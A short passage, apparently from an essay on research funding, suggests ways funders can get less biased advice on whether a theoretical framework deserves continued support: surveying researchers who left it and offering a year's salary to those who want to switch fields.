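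Funders can also ask people who learned a framework and then left. In the example of the ten honest experts, also asking the four who left would bring the average back from 14% to 10%. This takes almost no effort, but people who left may know only an old version of the theory, and some will want to justify leaving.

Finally, funders can make it easier to leave a framework by offering a year's salary to theorists who want to learn another field. Researchers who could afford to leave would find it easier to give honest advice about whether the work should continue, though the money wouldn't change how much they could produce by moving. The funder would get no research for that year, and a few people would take the money when they should have stayed.
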